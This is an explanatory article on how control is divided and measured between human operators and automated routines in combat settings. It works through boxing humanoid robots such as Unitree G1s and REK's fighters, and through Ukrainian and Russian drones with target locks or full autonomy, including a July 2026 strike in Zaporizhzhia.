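# Shared control between a person and automated routines in combat: how it is divided and how it is measured

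## What it means to share control in a fight

Shared control is an arrangement in which a person and a machine both shape the same action. Surgeons and drivers work this way with some of their equipment, as do people who fight with drones, interceptors and, as a sport, humanoid robots. The person, called the operator, commands, approves or supervises, and automated routines do the rest. These routines are the parts of the machine that select or carry out actions without a new human command, whether they run a fixed program or a learned policy. Engineers study how to divide the work so that the operator and machine perform well together. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers also care about the division because someone may have to answer for the harm.

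People and automated routines shared control of four G1 humanoids, made by the Chinese company Unitree, in a televised boxing tournament in Hangzhou on 25 May 2025. Qiao (2025) reported in *China’s Unitree Hosts World's First Android Boxing Contest* that people controlled all four robots remotely. According to Live Science's *China pits rival humanoids against each other*, a trained balancing algorithm and a set of sensors kept the G1 upright with or without human commands. An engineer quoted by OODA Loop, a technology news site, said motion-control algorithms separate handling a G1 from driving a remote-controlled toy.

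Suppose such a robot also has a routine for timing its blows, though the news reports from Hangzhou mention none. When the operator presses "punch", the robot shifts its feet, waits a fifth of a second until the opponent's guard drops, and hits. How much of that punch did the person control?

### Authority, control and contribution

There are at least three answers, and arguments about human control often go wrong because people slide from one to another.

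*Assigned authority* means the decisions that the design or the rules give to the operator. In the example, only the operator may start an attack, so the operator decides whether to punch, while the machine controls the footwork and the exact timing of the blow. *Exercised control* means the commands, approvals and interventions that the operator actually gave, which here is a single button press. If the gamepad also has a cancel button, the operator had the authority to call the punch back but did not use it. *Causal contribution* is the difference that the operator's input made to what happened. Finding it requires asking what would have happened without the press.

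A causal contribution is awkward to express as a share, as an example with invented numbers shows. Without a press, the robot never punches, so the chance of a hit is zero. With a press, the chance is 60% if the timing routine is on and 20% if it is off. Removing the person therefore lowers the chance by 60 percentage points, and removing the routine lowers it by 40. These contributions add up to 100 points, although there were only 60 to divide, because the 40 points that needed both the press and the routine are counted twice. Nothing about the punch itself determines how to divide those 40 points between the person and the routine.

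Suppose the robot also has a routine that throws a counter-punch whenever it detects an opening. The operator can still order any punch at any time, and has still pressed the button once, so the exercised control is unchanged. But the operator's causal contribution has fallen to almost nothing, because the robot would have thrown the same punch a moment later anyway. The reverse mismatch is also possible. If the rules leave all striking to the machine and give the operator only the footwork, a skilled operator who keeps steering the opponent into a corner could account for most of the hits without the authority to throw any punches.

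Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give several reasons why a person's authority in an automated system may not match their real influence. An operator may have a duty without the power to fulfil it, as when a referee penalises the operator for blows after the bell but the gamepad has no stop button. Or there is a stop button, but the machine is too fast or too opaque for anyone to use it in time. The mismatch can also be purely statistical, when an operator is free to override everything but hardly changes the likely outcome because of how the machine and its surroundings behave. Against an opponent whose guard almost never drops, for example, few punches land whatever the operator presses. So an operator can have authority before the fight starts, but their influence depends on how the fight goes. The ResQu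 model uses information theory to measure the person's average influence.

"Responsibility" is a looser word for some of the same things, and philosophers and lawyers distinguish four kinds. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job, such as the operator's duty to keep the robot within the rules. Causal responsibility is the person's actual contribution to the outcome. Moral responsibility concerns whether the person deserves blame or praise, and legal responsibility concerns whether a court can impose punishment or compensation. Causal responsibility often matters to blame and liability, but it does not settle either. Douer and Meyer point out that the law may hold a person fully responsible for an outcome that they contributed very little to and lacked the control to prevent.

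### Four stages of an action

The punch had few parts, but more complicated actions are easier to discuss once they are divided up. The standard division comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which sorts the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Engineers can automate each of these to any degree between fully manual and fully automatic, and the degree can differ for each one within the same machine.

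Two Ukrainian systems described in an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief make a useful comparison with the boxing robot. Avengers is a software platform that searches drone and camera feeds for enemy equipment. People then validate the targets and allocate the munitions. Octopus is an interceptor drone that finds and destroys incoming Russian drones without needing a person to approve each intercept.

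| | Taking in information | Analysing it | Choosing | Carrying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing robot in the example | Operator watches the ring; sensors track balance and the opponent's guard | Operator judges the fight; routine detects the opening | Operator picks the punch; routine picks the instant | Routine |
| Avengers | Drones and cameras | Routine | People | People, using separate weapons |
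| Octopus | Routine | Routine | Routine, under rules that people set beforehand | Routine |

On a single scale of "level of autonomy", Octopus would rank near the top, and the other two systems might well sit side by side in the middle. Yet those two are nearly opposites. In the ring, the person does most of the looking and judging and the machine does the moving, whereas with Avengers the machine does the looking and much of the judging, and people act on the result. A single number hides this difference, but single scales have still been popular. Sheridan, who had earlier helped draw up a scale of ten levels, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

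The stages also depend on each other. A person may control the whole third stage but have only the machine's output from the second stage on which to base a choice. Douer and Meyer describe operators who must decide solely on the basis of automated input that they cannot check. These operators have full authority to choose, but the automated analysis has already determined much of the decision.

Automating a stage also changes the work left to the human, a point Parasuraman and colleagues make about automation in general. With the timing routine, for example, an operator who knows that the robot will wait for an opening should press the button earlier than an unaided boxer would punch, and has to learn how long the robot tends to wait.

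### In, on and out of the loop

Military debate mostly uses different terms, which describe a person's role when a weapon applies force. With a human *in the loop*, the machine applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine applies force by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine selects and attacks a target without a person authorising the attack, watching it or being able to stop it. In terms of the four stages, these phrases describe who has authority over the step from choosing an action to carrying it out, but not who gathered or analysed the information.

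Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, roughly matches "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones. But the Pentagon distinguishes its categories by who selected the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A munition can therefore lose its radio link, strike without last-second approval, and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target beforehand.

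The same aircraft can have an operator in the loop or on the loop, depending on how its owner chooses to run it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can run an entire mission by itself under supervision. Yet Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts a human in the loop.

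Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. The US Department of Defense requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement concerns assigned authority. It gives no figure for how much control an operator must exercise in a given attack, or for how much difference that control must make. The policy may change, because in mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the governing directive within 90 days.

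*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. The revision predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It calls the first kind "human in the loop", which is a stricter use of the phrase than most people's, because initiating an attack is more than authorising one that a machine has proposed. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe present practice accurately, but it doesn't settle what "in the loop" means.

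Robotics has several terms for control that falls between manual and fully autonomous. *Teleoperation* is control from a distance by continuous or frequent human commands. In *supervisory control*, the operator sets goals, monitors the machine and steps in when necessary. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces this idea to William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, who proposed it for cases where direct control was infeasible, such as those with long time delays. *Shared control* came out of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, in systems for space work that observed the user's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the action to suit. In *traded control*, the person and the machine take turns. Every such design needs *arbitration*, a rule for how human and machine commands combine or which prevails. With the boxing robot, the person decides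 whether to punch by pressing a button, and the routine sets the timing.

### Why fighting strains the division

Most research on shared control comes from settings where nobody is trying to make it fail. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues sorted by application, 49 covered assistive robots, 46 general manipulation, 35 medical robots and 11 unmanned aircraft. None of the categories was combat. An opponent, unlike a cup that a robotic arm reaches for, moves deliberately to make the reach fail. Li Gaofeng, a robotics researcher at Zhejiang University quoted by Asia Times on the Hangzhou tournament, said combat is hard for humanoids partly because they must manage their own movements while also reacting to the other robot's.

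When an opponent adapts, the target an operator chose may no longer exist. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover and are no longer in the formation the operator chose. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful whether the operator's original choice still covers what they hit.

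Operators also have little time to act. One of the Hangzhou teams chose a gamepad over voice commands and motion sensing because it had the smallest lag between command and response. In air defence the margin can be fractions of a second, which is the argument for letting Octopus fire without approval. A large number of decisions also leaves little time for each, even when none is urgent. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. Many analysts can divide the work, but the volume explains the worry that validation turns into rubber-stamping, with people keeping their authority and continuing to click but having less effect on the outcome.

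Shared control also depends on the communication link. Delay was the original reason for supervisory control, but the delay to a spacecraft is predictable, while an enemy will try to jam a radio link when losing it does the most harm. Weapon designers respond by giving the machine enough automation to carry on alone. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, that operates where radio control is impossible and can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself. When a weapon has a human on the loop, the operator's only power is to stop the attack, and if the link breaks, the stop command no longer arrives. The weapon then goes from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" in mid-flight, without any change in the rules for its use.

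Designers therefore have to decide where the person's part ends and what happens at that point. They have four main ways to share control. They can divide the work by layer, so that the person picks the move while routines control balance and joints, as in robot boxing. They can divide it by phase, as when a person flies a drone towards the target and a routine takes over for the last stretch. They can divide it by approval, so that the machine proposes or begins an attack and the person permits or stops it. Or they can mix the commands, so that signals from the person and the machine control the same movement at the same time.

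## Robot boxing: the person picks the move, the machine performs it

A humanoid robot can have dozens of joints, too many for one person to move individually during a fight. Dividing control by layer avoids this problem by assigning decisions according to how quickly they must be made. The operator makes the slower decisions, such as whether to advance and which strike to throw, while routines on the robot make the faster ones, such as how far to bend the left knee in the next fiftieth of a second.

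*Roboty okładają się pięściami i ostrzami na ringu. Ludzie tylko trzymali kontroler* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the American company Robot Entertainment Kombat (REK) ran three robot bouts in San Francisco on 20 November 2026. People beside the ring decided where the robots moved, which way they attacked and when they struck. AI-assisted systems kept the robots balanced and controlled their posture.

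### From the button to the motors

REK has not disclosed its algorithms, but other developers have described similar machines in enough detail to trace a command from the gamepad to the motors. 1X's *NEO's Hands* explains how a joystick moves the company's home robot. *RoboStriker* (2026) describes a research system in which two Unitree G1s box without operators and gives the settings of the lower layers. A typical strike would go through four steps.

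| Step | What it settles | Who or what decides | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamepad | Whether to strike, with what, and when | Operator | Once per strike |
| Motion generator | The path of the body through the strike | Routine that engineers trained beforehand | Whenever the command changes |
| Balance controller | A target position for each joint | Learned policy | 50 times a second in RoboStriker |
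| Joint motors | The turning force at each joint | Fixed formula | Many times between one target and the next |

When the operator orders a hook, the button press specifies almost nothing about the movement, so the motion generator has to supply a sequence of body poses. In 1X's robot, this generator turns the joystick's direction into such a sequence and smooths the transitions between behaviours. A fighting robot's poses often come from recordings of human movement. The Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend (URKL), a league that the Chinese manufacturer EngineAI launched in 2026, gives its teams motion data for a jab, a hook, a front kick and a spinning kick. In the qualifying stage, EngineAI's *Competition Rules* (2026) require teams to train those strikes on the official data alone, so other people determined the form of the hook months before the operator orders it.

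The balance controller then has to follow those poses without letting the robot fall. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries movements and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, told Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) that such a controller handles "the body coordination, collision avoidance, balance, all that stuff". Most of the information it needs is about the robot's own body. In the simulated G1 boxing match of *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), 86 numbers describe the robot's own state, including its tilt, the position and speed of 23 joints and its previous action. A separate group of numbers describes the opponent's position and gloves, and matters more for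 choosing a strike than for staying upright.

At the last step, each motor works like a spring with a damper. The usual formula is

torque = *k*ₚ × (target angle − actual angle) − *k*_d × joint speed.

The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second slows it down. RoboStriker sets *k*ₚ = *I*ω² and *k*_d = 2*I*ζω, where *I* is the inertia that the joint has to move, ω is 10 and ζ, the damping ratio, is 2. This makes *k*ₚ 100 times the inertia and *k*_d 40 times. Because the damping ratio is above 1, the joint returns to its target slowly and doesn't swing past it. When the opponent knocks an arm off its path, the first term pulls it back without anyone having to decide to.

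The G1 in *RoboStriker*'s January 2026 simulations has 29 degrees of freedom, so a policy running 50 times a second would set 725 joint targets during a half-second hook. The operator makes only one decision, pressing the button, but comparing the number of decisions would understate the operator's contribution because the hook would not happen without that press.

How much the upper layer can convey to the lower one also matters. In RoboStriker, a second learned policy takes the operator's place and passes its choices down as a short list of numbers. A version with the list cut from 32 numbers to 8 won only 7.1% of the time against the 32-number version. No people took part in that experiment, but a gamepad that offers six strikes also limits what its operator can order.

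Some controls let the person direct part of the movement that would otherwise be automated. REK's pilots can wear a virtual-reality headset and hold controllers whose movements the robot copies. The pilot then guides the path of the arms as well as deciding to punch, while balance remains automated.

### What the Hangzhou teams controlled

GMT8 Press' *The World's First Humanoid Robot Combat Tournament Concludes* reports that operators at the Hangzhou tournament of May 2025 mostly used handheld controllers, and that voice control had a substantial delay. One team preferred the gamepad for its lower lag, which gave the operator more control over the timing of a punch but less over its form than motion sensing would have.

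The operators chose the tactics and had to adjust them quickly in response to the opponent's moves, according to eHangzhou's *World's first humanoid robot boxing match kicks off in China* (2025). The robots kept themselves upright, using recovery movements that ran without a command, such as lowering the centre of gravity or swinging the arms. According to Live Science, Unitree had taught them these movements and had trained the balance policy by hitting robots from different angles. Popular Science's *In world's first humanoid boxing match, gloating robot face plants* (2025) also mentions brief autonomous actions that engineers had programmed beforehand, but does not identify them.

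The scoring weighted the automated part heavily. According to Asia Times, a punch to the head or body earned one point and a kick three. A robot lost five points for falling and ten for failing to get up within eight seconds, which also ended the round. Each match had three rounds of two minutes, after a separate session in which the robots demonstrated set actions.

Given these numbers, the operator's best choice depends on the robot's balance. If half of a robot's kicks land, each kick earns 1.5 points on average, and kicking loses more points than it gains if the robot falls in more than 30% of its attempts. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that August, kickboxing robots tended to fall when they missed a kick, according to Smithsonian magazine's *World's First 'Robot Olympics' Featured Soccer, Kickboxing and Lots of Falling Down* (2025). An operator who uses only punches may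 therefore look cautious when the reason is that the robot kicks badly.

### The fights of 2026

At an exhibition in Las Vegas alongside the CES electronics show in January 2026, people again controlled the robots remotely. Humanoid Guide's *Teleoperated humanoids box at CES side event in Las Vegas arena* describes robots that mirrored their pilots' movements in real time, and credits the pilots with punches, defensive motions and "balance corrections". The claim about balance is doubtful, or at least incomplete. A pilot can steady a robot by making it step back. But a controller that runs 50 times a second updates ten times in the fifth of a second a person might take to react, so the finer corrections almost certainly came from software. The article relies on another outlet's report and doesn't explain how the control system worked.

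REK's division of labour is clearer. According to *Le combat en cage « humain vs robot » était illégal*, which cites the company among its sources, the pilot decides the intention, timing and choice of strikes. Software from REK's partner Reflex Arc keeps the robot balanced and manages its programmed movements. None of the robots at REK's September event fought autonomously. At the November event, the robots still did not decide when to attack or defend, according to VietNamNet's *Robot hình người tung cước, đấu lưỡi dao trên võ đài*.

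URKL lets its teams decide more of how control is divided. Its knockout-stage rules permit any control method, including remote control, teleoperation and autonomous policies, so a robot with a pilot could face one without. EngineAI's founder, Zhao Tongyang, expects autonomous robots to dominate eventually. At the league's launch, he argued that remote control responds too slowly for intense fights, according to Exame's *Primeira liga comercial de luta entre robôs humanoides estreia na China* (2026).

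Even a URKL team with a pilot has to automate some actions. In the qualifying stage, a robot must get up from both its front and its back without human intervention. It earns full marks for doing so within three seconds and none after twenty. All teams use the same model, EngineAI's T800, but in the knockout stage they may not compete with the official software. They must submit their own control programs for inspection before a match, and the organiser secures the robots afterwards to check the software again. The league therefore tests the people who wrote and trained the lower layers of control as well as the pilots.

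In the opening bout on 16 July 2026, one robot kept punching after its head came off. Zhang (2026), in *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on*, relays the organisers' explanation that core systems in the torso kept it going without the sensors in the head. This is good evidence that the lower layers could work without those sensors, but it doesn't show who or what chose the remaining punches, since a pilot at the ringside can still see the opponent when the robot cannot.

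No published percentage split between pilot and machine appears to exist for any of these fights.

### When nobody steers

ROBO-ONE, a Japanese tournament for two-legged fighting robots, held its first autonomous competition well before these leagues began. Sixteen robots entered and chose their own moves while their owners watched. IEEE Spectrum described the event as uneventful for long stretches, with some spectacular moments. The robots had to carry all their sensors but could connect wirelessly to an outside computer. Some used depth cameras to locate the opponent, but many successful entrants used simple infrared or ultrasonic sensors, which were enough because there was nothing else in the ring to detect.

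The current rules for ROBO-ONE's Light class are stricter, requiring autonomous robots to rely on onboard sensors and computers (ROBO-ONE, 2025). RoboStriker's physical robots would not qualify. Their policies run on the G1s' own processors, but an external motion-capture system determines the robots' relative positions by tracking markers on their pelvises 100 times a second.

An owner at ROBO-ONE still has some control during the bout. The robot must start and stop at the referee's signals, and at those moments the owner may radio it to start, stop or relax its joints. An owner who touches the controller at any other time gets a yellow card, so the rules suggest hanging it around the neck, ready for an emergency. If the robot behaves dangerously and the referee or judges order a stop, the owner must halt it at once. In military terms, the owner is on the loop, but mostly needs the referee's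 permission to stop the robot.

One exception lets the owner of an autonomous robot influence the fighting itself. During the last 30 seconds, which ROBO-ONE calls "Ultimate Time", only special techniques such as throws and spinning kicks count as knockdowns. The owner may use a computer or wireless controller to signal to the robot that this period has begun. The signal can switch the robot to a different way of fighting that the owner programmed beforehand.

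Most human influence comes even earlier, when the builder decides how near the opponent must be before the robot attacks, which technique it tries first and what it does when it loses sight of its target. The rules forbid attacks on a fallen opponent, and autonomous robots are exempt only during Ultimate Time, so the builder must also give the robot a way to detect a fall. A builder who gets all this right can win without controlling any of the individual blows. ROBO-ONE lets autonomous entrants use radio control in the qualifying round, so the same person may have fought that round by hand.

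### Where the layers come apart

Delay affects the upper layer most. Suppose an opponent's guard drops for 0.3 seconds. The operator needs 0.2 seconds to notice and press the button, the command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the robot and start the motion, and the fist needs 0.3 seconds to arrive. The punch lands 0.3 seconds after the guard has come back up. With these numbers, which are invented but plausible, an operator who waits for an opening will always miss it and has to predict the next one. The main attraction of dividing control by layer is that the balance controller does not wait for the operator, so a slow link makes the robot miss punches without necessarily making it fall.

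After a fall, the operator can do little until the robot is standing again. In August 2026, Hiroyuki Osone won an REK event in San Francisco after his robot went down. He got it back up with a sequence he had practised in REK's simulator, which uses the same balance system as the real robots. His skill was in knowing the routine and when to use it. In one of the November bouts, a robot could not get up after a kick and left on a stretcher after about 90 seconds of fighting.

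The balance controller can also alter a strike the operator ordered. A controller like 1X's has to follow the planned poses and keep the robot upright, and these aims conflict if, for example, the opponent shoves the robot just as it starts a hook. A policy trained mainly to avoid falling may then shorten the punch or take a step first. The operator sees a late, weak hook and cannot easily tell whether the link, the controller or their own timing caused it. Accounts of the fights mention delayed reactions, wobbles and falls, but do not show how often a controller cut a punch short.

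Automation can even produce violent movement that nobody ordered. In July 2025, an REK robot hanging from a crane thrashed hard enough to bring the crane down. Futurism's *Humanoid Robots Are Beating Each Other to Pulp* (2025) relays the explanation that the robot's usual way of stabilising itself did not work because its feet were off the ground. A routine that is useful in the ring had become dangerous when the robot was suspended.

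Spectators make similar attributions in earnest. TechEBlog's *First Robot Boxing Match Unitree G1 Hangzhou* notes that a person called Lu Xin operated the Hangzhou champion, "AI Strategist", so a person supplied much of its strategy. When that robot waved its arms over a fallen opponent and then tripped over the opponent's head, Popular Science called it "gloating". URKL has since begun awarding a point for a taunt of at least three seconds during a knockdown count, and the teams design the motion in advance. eWeek's *Chinese Humanoid Robot Wins Boxing Match Against Human* (2026) credits a G1 with quick reactions in a bout against a journalist, but does not mention whether anyone was controlling it.

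People can also give the pilot too much credit. After REK put the influencer Frankie LaPenna in a cage with its robots in September 2026, *Le combat en cage « humain vs robot » était illégal* concluded that every blow he took resulted from a human decision. That is fair about the decision to strike, which matters to the separate question of who is liable for injuries. But Reflex Arc's software worked out how to swing a leg that hard and keep the robot standing, so a pilot can order a spinning kick without being able to perform one.

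## Drones and aircraft: control that passes from person to machine during an attack

In many drone attacks, the person and the machine control different phases, whereas a boxing robot's pilot and balance controller both work throughout the fight. The handover is important because the machine makes any decision that the person has not made by then.

### The order of an attack

An attack by a small explosive drone runs through launch, search, choice of target, lock, final approach and impact. In the usual arrangement in Ukraine, the pilot launches the drone, searches by watching its video, decides what to attack and marks the target on the screen. The software then holds the lock, which means it tracks the marked object as the picture changes, and steers the drone towards it until impact.

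El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems. He says that many Ukrainian drones have such a lock, which is useful because pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. Russian jamming is the main cause, but the drone's own movement can also interrupt the signal. The Hornet attack drone, for example, communicates with its operator through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can break the antenna's contact with the satellites.

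Until the drone locks onto its target, the pilot can turn it away. After the lock, the pilot can still call off the attack if the link holds and the drone accepts an abort command, but a person can't react quickly enough to do so in the last fraction of a second. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even though a person chose the target.

The final approach is short, but the target's surroundings can change before the drone hits. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026. The drone had to find a moving light armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres away, and then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone needs 18 seconds to fly 500 metres. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 150 metres in that time, and may end up next to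 a house that was not close to it when the pilot handed over control.

The ministry said that a human makes the decision to use this technology. That could be true even if the person decided only to switch on the guidance, and did not decide to hit a particular vehicle.

### When the link breaks before anyone has chosen

If jamming cuts the link during the final approach, the drone still attacks what the pilot marked. During the search, the drone's response to losing the link depends on its programming. It might land, turn back, fly on to a preset point or look for a target by itself. In the last case, the enemy's jamming determines when the choice of target passes from the person to the machine.

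Accounts conflict on how often control passes to the machine. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Zhluktenko says all the systems now deployed keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. The Cipher Brief likewise describes full autonomy as rare and most automation as help with the final approach, navigation or avoiding collisions. But UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who sees AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every video of long-range strikes on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units release.

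Some of this may be a disagreement about words. A drone that can choose a target has not necessarily done so in combat. Reacquisition, as engineers call it, also falls somewhere between holding a lock and searching. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, smoke hides it, and the software finds a truck when the smoke clears. The software has carried out the pilot's choice if it is the same truck, but has selected a new target if it is not, and a video of the hit may not show which happened.

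Automatic navigation adds to the confusion about who controls a drone. Some drones find their way without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored maps. The navigation system often flies most of the route, but either a person or software may pick the target at the end.

### Why the share of flight time misleads

The share of a flight that a person steered is a flawed measure of human control, as three invented flights of 10 kilometres each show.

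| Flight | Share of the distance the person steers | Who picks the object to hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot flies 9.5 km and marks a truck; software steers the last 500 m | 95% | Person |
| Pilot flies 9.5 km and releases the drone to attack any vehicle it recognises | 95% | Machine |
| Planner picks one particular bridge; software flies the whole route | 0% | Person |

The two pilots get the same score, although only one of them chose what to destroy. The planner gets zero despite fully determining the target. Measuring time instead of distance gives the same scores if the drone flies at a steady speed. Giving extra weight to the final seconds is worse, because it lowers the score of the pilot who chose the truck and still doesn't distinguish that flight from the one in which the machine chose.

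Manufacturers' percentages for automation similarly don't show how much a person decides. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian interceptor system automates 95% of the process of bringing down an attacking drone. The remaining 5% could be confirming that the object is a Russian drone, in which case the person decides whether the attack happens, or carrying the interceptor to its launcher, in which case the person may decide very little.

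A more useful description lists each decision, whether a person or the machine made it, and how long a person could still reverse it. Reports from Ukraine often contain enough detail to attempt this, although some are more reliable than others.

### Last-stretch guidance in use

The evidence is strongest for automated guidance over the last stretch of an attack. Operators describe it, companies sell it, and Hindustan Times reports that both armies use it routinely. An early public example was Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian military aircraft at their bases. Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, judged around that time that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at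 scale.

By September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was claiming that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The number of strikes can't be worked out from that figure alone, and a government at war has reasons to publicise its progress. An increase is still believable because it fits what operators say about jamming.

### The claim of June 2026: ten drones without a link

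Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had searched part of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and attacked whatever their software recognised. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his statement that there was no connection to the drones and no video to watch. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* adds that the drones covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before they switched to full autonomy. The Ukrainians concluded from later flights by piloted drones that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

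Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and nobody has produced a video of the attack. He makes drones and was speaking at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, so he had an interest in impressing people. However, he seems less likely to have invented the story because he was admitting to something that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits. The date is also unclear. Small Wars Journal puts the test in about mid-2024, whereas Glavcom places it both two years ago and during the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023.

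The evidence that the test killed anyone is weaker than the evidence that it took place. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and artillery and piloted drones were also killing people there, so the bodies and wrecked truck found on a later flight do not by themselves show which weapon hit them. Even if the test did kill people, they may not have been the first to die this way. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter had attacked autonomously in Libya, although nobody confirmed that it killed anyone.

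Kokhanovskyy says the ministry's ban kept the technology from wider use. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment took no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop.

If the account is accurate, people still chose the stretch of front and the time, and they accepted in advance that the drones would attack anything there that the software recognised. They gave up the chance to look at each person or vehicle and refuse the attack.

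### The strike of July 2026: a drone without an antenna

On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone called a Molniya exploded near people sheltering in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times, citing Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators, reported in August that the drone had flown without a remote pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained cameras and a small Nvidia computer but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The computer's memory was unencrypted, and specialists said they found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects the drone was to recognise and attack.

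On this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where the drone selected its own target, most likely the propane tanks, but it did not reach them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to get round a building near the station, and Hindustan Times reports that it hit the wall of an apartment block.

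Whether a person chose the target depends on how precisely the target is defined. Hindustan Times writes both that operators launched the drones towards a petrol station and that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Both statements can be true if the operators chose the station and the software chose an object inside it. The operators' choice probably mattered more to the people sheltering nearby, because a drone heading for any part of the station would have put them in danger.

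The table compares the usual arrangement with the two reported attacks, taking the descriptions at face value.

| Phase | Piloted drone with target lock | Test near Chasiv Yar | Strike on Zaporizhzhia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | Person | Person | Person |
| Flight to the area | Person | Unclear | Machine, on a programmed course |
| Search | Person, by video | Machine | Machine, near the petrol station |
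| Choice of object | Person | Machine | Machine, from categories set beforehand |
| Lock and final approach | Person marks the target; machine steers | Machine | Machine |
| Last chance to stop the attack | Just before impact, or when the link breaks | When the drones cut their link | Launch |

The evidence about the drone that killed three people has some gaps. Ukrainian officials showed the Times the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, and reporters photographed the computer in each. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article, although investigators say they examined it. The Insider writes that the computers came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. The claims about the fatal drone may therefore rest partly on its resemblance to the drones around it. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computer was its Jetson Orin,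 but this does not establish what software it ran.

### What a missing antenna proves

Commentators have relied heavily on the drone's apparent lack of an antenna. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drone had a chip and cameras but "apparently no antenna", and that these facts led Ukrainian air defence commanders to conclude that it was fully autonomous.

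If the drone had no antenna when it took off, nobody could steer it or call it back by radio, so the last chance to stop the attack was at launch. Because an explosion can tear an antenna off, the two largely intact drones are better evidence on this point than fragments of the one that exploded.

But a missing antenna is poor evidence about who chose the target. An operator can enter a building's coordinates before launch, and the drone can then fly there and explode without receiving another signal. It can also carry a stored picture of a particular building that a person selected. For decades, cruise missiles have attacked targets that people chose in advance, without anyone steering them at the end.

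It does not even rule out live control, because both armies control some drones through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them and gives off no radio signal, though investigators would expect to find the spool. Radio silence is even weaker evidence, since a drone that only receives commands transmits nothing.

Investigators can learn more about the choice of target from the code. If the drone carried a list of object types and could steer towards whatever matched, its designers had let the machine make the final selection. But the code doesn't show whether the drone did this on 6 July. A record of what the software recognised during the flight would be stronger evidence, but Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link may leave neither operator logs nor video. The point of impact also reveals little about the choice of target, because the drone hit a wall on the way.

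So probably nobody was controlling the drone when it exploded. Its software had plausibly picked the object it was flying towards, but that is less certain.

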